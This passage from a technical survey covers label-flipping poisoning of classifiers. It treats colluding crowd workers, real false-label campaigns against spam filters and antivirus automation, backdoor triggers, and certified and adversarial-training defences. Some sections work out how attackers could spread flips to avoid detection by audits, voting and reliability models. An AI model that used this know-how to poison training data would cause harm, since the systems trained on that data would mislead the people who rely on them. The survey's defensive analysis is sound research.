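Even with a perfect audit, the number of confirmed errors would nearly double at most, and the flagged set would grow by less than half. Reviewers who checked 200 flagged labels would find about 133 wrong instead of 102. They could recognise the increase if they had audited earlier data from the same source. Otherwise the results would not look unusual, because the confirmed share ranged from 15% to 90% across the ten datasets and a 6.3% error rate is close to those of ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

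If reviewers correct every label they confirm is wrong, they remove the attacker's flips even if they don't recognise the attack. Recognising the attack matters when the audit misses some flips, because it gives the defender a reason to keep looking.

A breakdown by class pair is the easiest way to spot the published truck attack. People rarely confuse trucks with deer, so the attack's 1,000 or more trucks labelled "deer" would stand out if the audit caught most of them.

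This check is much weaker for classes that people confuse. At the rates in CIFAR-10N, honest workers would label 1,250 to 1,500 of the 5,000 trucks as automobiles, about as many as the whole attack changes. Dey and Islam's second set of flips targets two similar classes, dogs and cats, and an attacker who can choose the classes could likewise pick a pair that honest workers often confuse.

Knowing who assigned each label can help detect flips when the class pair doesn't. Suppose 100 workers each label 500 of the images, and an honest worker gets about 17 wrong. If ten colluders supply all the flips, each has more than 160 wrong labels. Checking 30 labels from each worker would expose the colluders, who would have about ten errors each, compared with about one for an honest worker.

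If 50 colluders share the flips, each has only about 46 errors. At CIFAR-10N's error rate, an honest worker would have about 88 errors and a colluder about 113. Ordinary differences in care between workers could easily explain that gap.

The same applies to submission time. If the labels arrive in ten equal batches and the attacker puts every flip in one of them, about 32% of the labels in that batch are wrong, compared with 3.3% in the others. If the attacker spreads the flips evenly, every batch has an error rate of about 6.3% and none stands out.

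### False labels sent to mail filters and malware services

People submit false labels to deployed systems. The clearest evidence comes from webmail, where filters use users' reports to identify spam. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of these reports at a large provider and found that spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam from compromised accounts. These votes let the computers sending the spam keep doing so for longer.

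Existing methods couldn't detect this practice, so Ramachandran and colleagues developed one that groups accounts. It identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The provider's own data is strong evidence that the practice existed on a large scale, but the number of accounts is an estimate from the detection method.

Gmail faced the same kind of attack. Bursztein, who worked on anti-abuse at Google, counts at least four large-scale attempts to skew the filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This first-hand account is brief and omits how many reports each attempt involved and whether any of them changed the filter's decisions.

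Bursztein recommends that a service limit how much of the training data any small group of users supplies, compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and require it to pass a test on a trusted "golden" dataset before launch. A limit per user is less useful against attackers with many accounts, because at ten labels each, 1,500 flips would take only 150 accounts. The other two defences can detect a general shift in the filter's decisions, but they would miss a backdoor unless the traffic or the golden dataset contained the trigger.

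The best-documented case of harm involves antivirus software. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that on 6 March 2013 someone fed Microsoft's automated system hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware. The next day, the system wrongly classified three harmless programs as malware, including a Brother printer installer. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft fixed it within eight hours.

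Batchelder and Jia (2013) report in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* that the attacker used the anonymity network Tor to upload about 300 of the files to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. Antivirus companies flagged the files and shared them with one another, which made the false verdicts look better supported than they were. A second wave of about 2,000 junk files followed from 29 April. Two crafted files ended up in the test set of AV-Test, an independent testing laboratory.

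The company is describing its own failure, with dates and named files, so this is about as firm as public evidence gets. But it isn't a pure case of label flipping, because the attacker wrote the files. The affected system also used automated rules to generate detection signatures, and neither account describes a classifier trained on the false labels.

Microsoft afterwards asked companies that share samples to state where each file came from, and stopped its automation from giving credit for other vendors' detections of such files. Batchelder and Jia also looked back over three months for signs that someone had used Microsoft's products in an attack of this kind. They found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. There may have been no other attacks, or the search may have missed them.

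The evidence for another VirusTotal case is much weaker. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, McAfee researchers found a set of altered ransomware samples that all had the same compile time. Someone had made them with a tool that rewrites a program's code. Some of the variants wouldn't run but were still labelled as the original ransomware family. The entry is a second-hand summary, and the altered files alone don't show that anyone intended to corrupt a training set.

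Defenders noticed these campaigns because they were large, caused visible errors or left an obvious trace such as identical compile times. A small set of flips from ordinary accounts would leave none of these signs and could go undetected and unreported, so we can't estimate how common label attacks are from the known cases. None of the reports describes an attacker who calculated which labels would do the most harm, as FLIP and BadLabel do, so the evidence for optimized flips still comes from laboratory experiments.

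### Majority votes and colluding workers

Asking several people to label each example is the usual protection against bad labels. In CIFAR-10N, a vote among three workers roughly halved the error rate, from about 18% to 9%, because workers seldom made the same mistake on the same image. The published rates imply that all three agreed on the same wrong label for only about 240 of the 50,000 images. Wei and colleagues blocked workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, but a colluder who answers most questions honestly would pass that check.

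Colluding workers can agree in advance on a wrong label, such as "deer" for trucks. The table shows how many of the 5,000 trucks they could relabel this way if the platform assigns images at random and honest workers never make this mistake.

| Colluders' share of the workers | One label per image | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 150 | 13 | 1 |
| 10% | 500 | 140 | 43 |
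| 33% | 1,667 | 1,296 | 1,049 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Voting is very effective against a small group of colluders. With three votes per image, they would need to make up about a third of the workforce to relabel as many trucks as the published attack does. Even then, they could relabel only a random subset of the trucks.

Colluding workers can add more wrong labels when honest workers already confuse the two classes. Suppose each honest worker has a 25% chance of calling a truck an automobile, independently of the others. A majority vote of three workers then mislabels 16% of trucks without any attack, and 25% if a tenth of the workers always answer "automobile". The colluders add about 460 wrong labels this way, compared with 140 when they always answer "deer", because they often need only one honest mistake to complete a majority for "automobile".

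Random assignment matters more than the number of votes. If workers can choose their images, two colluding accounts can outvote the third worker on any image. To flip 1,500 labels of their choice, they need 3,000 of the 150,000 votes, or 2%. A rule against labelling an image twice doesn't prevent this if one person controls both accounts.

Worker-reliability models weight votes instead of counting them equally. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 model estimates how often each worker gives each answer for each true class. It then uses these estimates to weight the votes and re-estimate the true labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. This works well against careless workers and against colluders who lie often, as long as honest workers dominate the estimates.

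A colluding worker who mislabels only a few images keeps a good reputation. At CIFAR-10N's error rate, an honest worker with 500 images makes about 88 mistakes, give or take 8 or 9 by chance, so 15 deliberate flips would be hard to detect from the total. Test questions with known answers have the same problem, because an honest worker would get three or four out of 20 wrong.

These models also usually assume that workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose three workers are each 82% accurate, with their errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes. Two say "deer" and one says "truck". If the classes are equally common, the model gives odds of 41 to 1 in favour of "deer" over "truck", since two independent workers would rarely make the same mistake. If the two have colluded, their agreement is not evidence that the image shows a deer.

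A defender who keeps a record of every vote can look for collusion by counting how many images each pair of workers has in common. With 100 workers and three random votes per image, any two workers share about 30 of the 50,000 images by chance. Two accounts that choose 1,500 images to outvote together would therefore be easy to detect. But if 20 accounts split those 1,500 images evenly among their 190 pairs, each pair would share only about eight extra images, which is hard to distinguish from chance when checking one pair at a time.

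## Defences built for adversarial flips, with and without certificates

Checks on workers and batches can miss an attacker who spreads a few flips widely. A certificate proves that a given prediction stays the same if an attacker changes at most r training labels, in any pattern, so it doesn't depend on finding the flips. The average-risk bound for robust losses also holds for any pattern, but it doesn't guarantee the prediction for any single image.

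### What a certificate covers

A prediction's certified radius is the largest number of label flips, r, for which it is safe. An exact method calculates this number, while an incomplete method gives a lower bound, so the prediction may withstand more flips than the certificate guarantees. Researchers usually report certified accuracy at r flips, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and whose certificate covers r flips.

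The defender doesn't need the original labels to use a certificate. If a model trained on the received labels makes a prediction with a radius of 100, and the attacker flipped at most 100 labels, then the original labels are within that radius and would have led to the same prediction. But an attack can shrink the radius that the defender calculates. The published figures come from training sets that weren't attacked, so a defender under attack should expect smaller ones.

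A certified prediction can still be wrong, since the model might have made the same mistake with the original labels. The certificate also gives no guarantee if the attacker flips more than r labels, and the defender rarely knows how many the attacker can flip. On the other hand, certified accuracy assumes the worst set of flips for each test example separately, while a real attacker has to choose one set of flips for all the test examples and will usually do less damage.

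### Voting over randomly flipped labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gave the first certificates for individual predictions against data poisoning. Conceptually, the method makes a huge number of copies of the training set, flips each label with probability q, and trains a classifier on each copy. The classifiers then vote on a test example, and the winning class gets a share p of the votes.

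If an attacker flips r labels before the copying starts, the random flips partly hide the change, because they sometimes undo an attacker's flip and sometimes make the same flip in a copy of the original data. The vote can therefore shift only so far. For two classes, the winner stays the same as long as

r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)].

The table gives the number of flips this formula certifies.

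| Winner's share of the vote | q = 10% | q = 30% | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 99% | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8 | 34 |
| All but one vote in 10²⁰ | 12 | 65 | 275 |

With more random noise, the same vote share certifies robustness to more flips, but the classifiers become less accurate and the vote closer. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe a tighter bound that certifies about twice as many flips but takes longer to compute.

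Large certificates need votes so one-sided that no amount of sampling could measure them. With ten classes and q = 1.2%, certifying 175 flips with the simple formula requires the losing classes to share less than one vote in 10⁹⁹⁰. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore calculate a bound on the vote without training any classifiers on copies. They use a linear classifier fitted by least squares to fixed features, whose score for a test example is a weighted sum of the training labels:

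score = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ, with yᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

The classifier predicts class 1 if the score is at least one half. The weights αᵢ depend on the features, not the labels, so random flips turn the score into a sum of independent random terms. The Chernoff inequality, a standard limit on how far such a sum falls from its average, then bounds the losing class's share of the vote. The resulting certificate holds with certainty, and computing it took about as long as an ordinary prediction for most of the datasets.

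The next table shows certified accuracy on three datasets. Dogfish contains 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, and IMDB contains 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative.

| Dataset | 1 flip | 10 flips | 50 flips | 100 flips | 200 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, q = 1.2% | 71.8% | 71.6% | 68.0% | 62.3% | 44.9% |
| Dogfish, q = 0.01% | 89.5% | 86.7% | 71.5% | 51.7% | – |
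| IMDB, q = 1% | 62.8% | 59.8% | 56.9% | 53.9% | 48.0% |
| IMDB, q = 10% | 75.9% | 70.3% | 58.1% | 47.9% | 32.6% |

The Dogfish result is the most impressive. When Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an undefended network with label flips chosen for each test image, 10 flips cut its accuracy to 29% and 50 cut it to zero. The IMDB result is much weaker, because a classifier that always predicts "positive" would have a certified accuracy of 50% against any number of flips.

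The method also depends on good features that the attacker's labels haven't influenced. The Dogfish features came from a network trained on ImageNet photographs with all dogs and fish removed. For CIFAR-10, they came from SimCLR, which learns from images without labels. On all ten handwritten digits, with features from a simple statistical method, certified accuracy was only 57% even for a single flip.

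### One model for each part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the attacker's influence by splitting the training data into k parts, training one model on each part, and letting the models vote. Each label is in only one part, so r flips can change at most r votes.

Their variant for label flips sorts the images by pixel values and assigns them to the parts in turn, so changing a label can't move an image to another part. Since the attacker can't alter the images, every model can also learn from all of them without labels. For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi trained SimCLR once on all the images, then fitted a linear classifier to the labels in each part.

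Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 31 votes for "truck", 12 for "deer" and seven for other classes. In the worst case, each flip turns one truck vote into a deer vote, narrowing the lead by two. After nine flips, "truck" still wins by 22 to 21, but a tenth could put "deer" ahead by 22 to 21. The certificate therefore covers (31 − 12)/2 flips, rounded down to nine. The full formula first subtracts one from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie, which makes no difference here.

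The table shows what happens on CIFAR-10 as the number of parts grows.

| Parts | Labels per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips certified for half the test images | Most flips any vote can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 500 |

The last column is half the number of parts, because more flips than that could overturn even a unanimous vote. More parts therefore allow larger certificates but leave each model with fewer labels. Going from 50 to 1,000 parts lowers accuracy by about two points and raises the total training time from about 47 minutes to five and a half hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time to learn the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 flips, with an accuracy of about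 72%.

Most of this strength comes from assuming that the attacker changes only the labels. If the attacker can also add or remove images, the models can't safely share features. In that setting, Levine and Feizi's general method is 70.2% accurate with 50 parts and certifies half the test images against only nine changes. With 1,000 parts, its accuracy is 44.5%.

Their result for telling handwritten ones from sevens is an extreme case, because few tasks have classes that separate so cleanly without labels. They certified every correctly classified digit, 95.5% of the test set, against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. A clustering algorithm first sorted the digits into two groups without using any labels. They then gave each of 13,007 models one label, which determined only which group to call "one". The models voted on each prediction, so an attacker had to flip almost half the labels to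 change the result.

Partition voting also handles the group of 20 near-identical trucks that the audits got wrong. Fifteen flips can change at most 15 of the 1,000 votes, so "truck" still wins if it led by more than 30. Most of the models are trained without any of the 20 labels, so their votes depend on other trucks.

This protection probably lowers accuracy on unusual images. If a dataset contains 20 correctly labelled photographs of a rare kind of truck, most models are also trained without those labels, so the labels may not affect the vote. Overall accuracy would hardly change, because most images are ordinary.

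### Exact certificates

The partition certificate assumes that one flip always changes a model's vote, which is too pessimistic for a model trained on 1,000 labels. If it takes three flips to change each model's vote in the earlier example, the attacker needs 30 flips to change ten votes, and the certificate covers 29 flips instead of nine. To use this idea, the defender must know how many flips each model can withstand.

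*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) introduced the first exact certification method against label poisoning for neural networks. The method, LabelCert, relies on the fact that an infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss behaves like an SVM. The SVM's kernel, the neural tangent kernel, can be calculated from the network's architecture.

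LabelCert treats a wide neural network as an SVM and checks whether flipped training labels could change a prediction. This is a two-level problem, because the attacker chooses the labels and the SVM is then trained on them. LabelCert avoids retraining by replacing the inner training problem with the conditions that any trained SVM must satisfy. It then rewrites the whole problem with linear constraints and some binary variables, so a standard solver can search for the most harmful labels. If even those labels don't change the sign of the score, the prediction is safe. The output of a network of finite width w differs from the SVM's by an amount that shrinks roughly as (ln w)/√w, so the certificate is exact only in the limit of infinite width.

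Sabanayagam and colleagues applied LabelCert to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. These tasks often have very few labels. On a small social network of karate club members, flipping one well-chosen label reduced a standard graph network's accuracy by 50%. A version without the usual nonlinear activation was much more robust on this dataset, but the ranking of architectures varied between datasets.

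They also developed a collective certificate, which finds the single set of flips that does the most harm to the whole test set. For most architectures, extra flips did little additional harm over a range of intermediate flip rates. Certificates for single predictions can't show this directly because each one allows the attacker a different set of flips.

LabelCert's main drawback is computing time. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) puts its practical limit at 20 to 40 labels and two classes. The paper compares LabelCert with its own partition method on a two-class version of Cora-ML, a citation dataset. With 5% of the labels flipped, certified accuracy was 68.7% for LabelCert and 66.5% for the partition method, a small difference given how much the results varied. With 10% flipped, it was 32.6% for LabelCert and 36.2% for the partition method.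 LabelCert's certified accuracy can be lower even though its certificate is exact, because the two methods certify different models. At 20 to 40 labels, 10% is only two to four flips, and a model that always predicted the more common class would do better than either method.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* makes the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10. Its method, ScaLabelCert, keeps C small so that each label makes a fixed contribution to the SVM's score, as in the earlier example. The paper also certifies a kind of regression in which the contributions are fixed at any strength of regularization. A companion method, EnsembleCert, combines the results for all the parts to find the fewest label flips that would overturn the vote.

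With strongly regularized regression on CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified half of the correctly classified images against 219 flips using ten parts, but against only 173 using 1,000 parts. Many parts can therefore be unnecessary for a given type of model, and using ten saves a lot of training. However, 219 is still well below Levine and Feizi's 392, which applies to half of all test images, not only the correctly classified ones.

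A certified defence may not need to split the data and take a vote among several models, and splitting can reduce robustness. With one SVM trained on the whole dataset, ScaLabelCert gave useful certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. In a task of distinguishing ones from sevens, a single regression model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the best ensemble had reached zero.

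These certificates apply to neural networks only in a rather limited sense. The CIFAR-10 network has one infinitely wide hidden layer with no nonlinear activation, on top of SimCLR features, so it amounts to a linear classifier on those features. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) cover networks of ordinary width by tracking how far the flips could move each parameter during training. According to the ScaLabelCert paper, this method's bounds become useless within a few training steps, especially with many classes.

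### A budget of 1,500 flips, and inputs with a trigger

The published backdoor attack on trucks flips 1,500 labels, which is more than any of these certificates covers on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Flips certified on CIFAR-10 | Share of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random-flip voting | 175, for half the test images | 12% |
| EnsembleCert, 10 parts | 219, for half the correctly classified images | 15% |
| Partition voting, 1,000 parts | 392, for half the test images | 26% |
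| ScaLabelCert, one model | 1,000, for a smaller share of images | 67% |

Even with a unanimous vote, partition voting would need at least 3,000 parts to certify a prediction against 1,500 flips, which would leave each model about 17 labels for ten classes. An ensemble might well resist the attack without a certificate, because Jha and colleagues designed their flips for a single network trained on all the data, but that would be an experimental finding and not a guarantee.

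Certificates are more useful when something else limits the attacker's budget. In the earlier crowdsourcing example with random assignment and three votes per image, colluders making up 3% of workers could change about 130 of 50,000 labels. A vote among 1,000 models can certify its predictions on more than half the test images against that many flips. The certificate would no longer help if workers could choose which images to label.

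These certificates can cover an image with a trigger, unlike a bound on average accuracy. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says that partition voting protects against backdoors as well as ordinary targeted attacks, provided that the trigger doesn't already work on a model trained without poisoned data. The defender counts the votes for the image as it arrives, so they don't need to know whether it contains a trigger. If a truck image with a trigger gets 31 votes for "truck" and 12 for "deer", no set of nine label flips can make the ensemble classify it as a deer.

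The condition about clean data matters when classes are similar. Dey and Islam's network misclassified some dog images containing the trigger as cats even after training on correct labels, and a certificate could only certify those wrong predictions. The same reasoning applies to random-flip voting and ScaLabelCert, which also calculate a certificate for each input separately.

For a graph network, a trigger added to one node can also change the features of its neighbours, so the defender would have to recalculate the certificate on the altered graph. The published certified accuracies for all these methods come from ordinary test examples, and they may overstate the protection for triggered images because a trigger could make the vote closer.

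Clean accuracy also matters when choosing a defence. Without any attack, the vote among 1,000 models was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 89.5% that Dey and Islam's ResNet-32 reached with the backdoor. The two experiments used different models and features, but a defender who cares only about overall accuracy gains little from a certificate against such an attack. The certificate helps protect the predictions that the attacker wants to change.

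### Adversarial training without a certificate

FLORAL, by Bal and colleagues, trains an SVM against an attacker simulated during training. Like Robust DivideMix, it is designed to defend against adversarially chosen label flips but does not certify any prediction.

Each round of FLORAL has three steps:

1. The simulated attacker lists the B training examples with the largest weights in the SVM, which influence its boundary most.
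2. It flips the labels of k of them, chosen at random, with k much smaller than B.
3. The SVM takes one small training step on the altered labels and passes its new weights to the attacker.

With B = 50 and k = 5, for instance, each listed example has a 10% chance of a flip in any round. No influential label stays fixed throughout training, so the boundary can't depend too heavily on any one of them. If the data already contain an attacker's flips, these are often influential too, and the simulated attacker sometimes flips them back, which Bal and colleagues call implicit sanitization.

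Ordinary adversarial training would instead look for the flips that most increase the loss, which for an SVM are those furthest from the boundary. Bal and colleagues avoid this because they consider such flips less harmful, though the earlier ten-dataset comparison gives some reason to doubt that.

Bal and colleagues prove that if the SVM's weights start close enough to an equilibrium of this game and the training steps are small enough, the weights stay close and converge to it. This stability guarantee doesn't bound how many test predictions a real attacker could change, and a stable solution can still be inaccurate.

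The evidence for FLORAL's protection is therefore experimental. Bal and colleagues report that it stayed more accurate than the robust baselines they tested as the attacker's budget grew. They also tested it against ALFA, ALFA-tilt and the greedy attack that Paudice and colleagues used. On the IMDB film reviews, adding FLORAL to a fine-tuned RoBERTa recovered much of the large accuracy loss caused by chosen flips. To handle several classes, the method trains one SVM per class, each with its own simulated attacker.

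These tests cover attacks on overall accuracy. FLORAL doesn't simulate triggers, so its results give no direct evidence about label-only backdoors. Its simulated attacker follows one rule for choosing flips. Good results against three other attacks suggest that the protection extends beyond that rule, but a new attack could still use flips that its training didn't cover.
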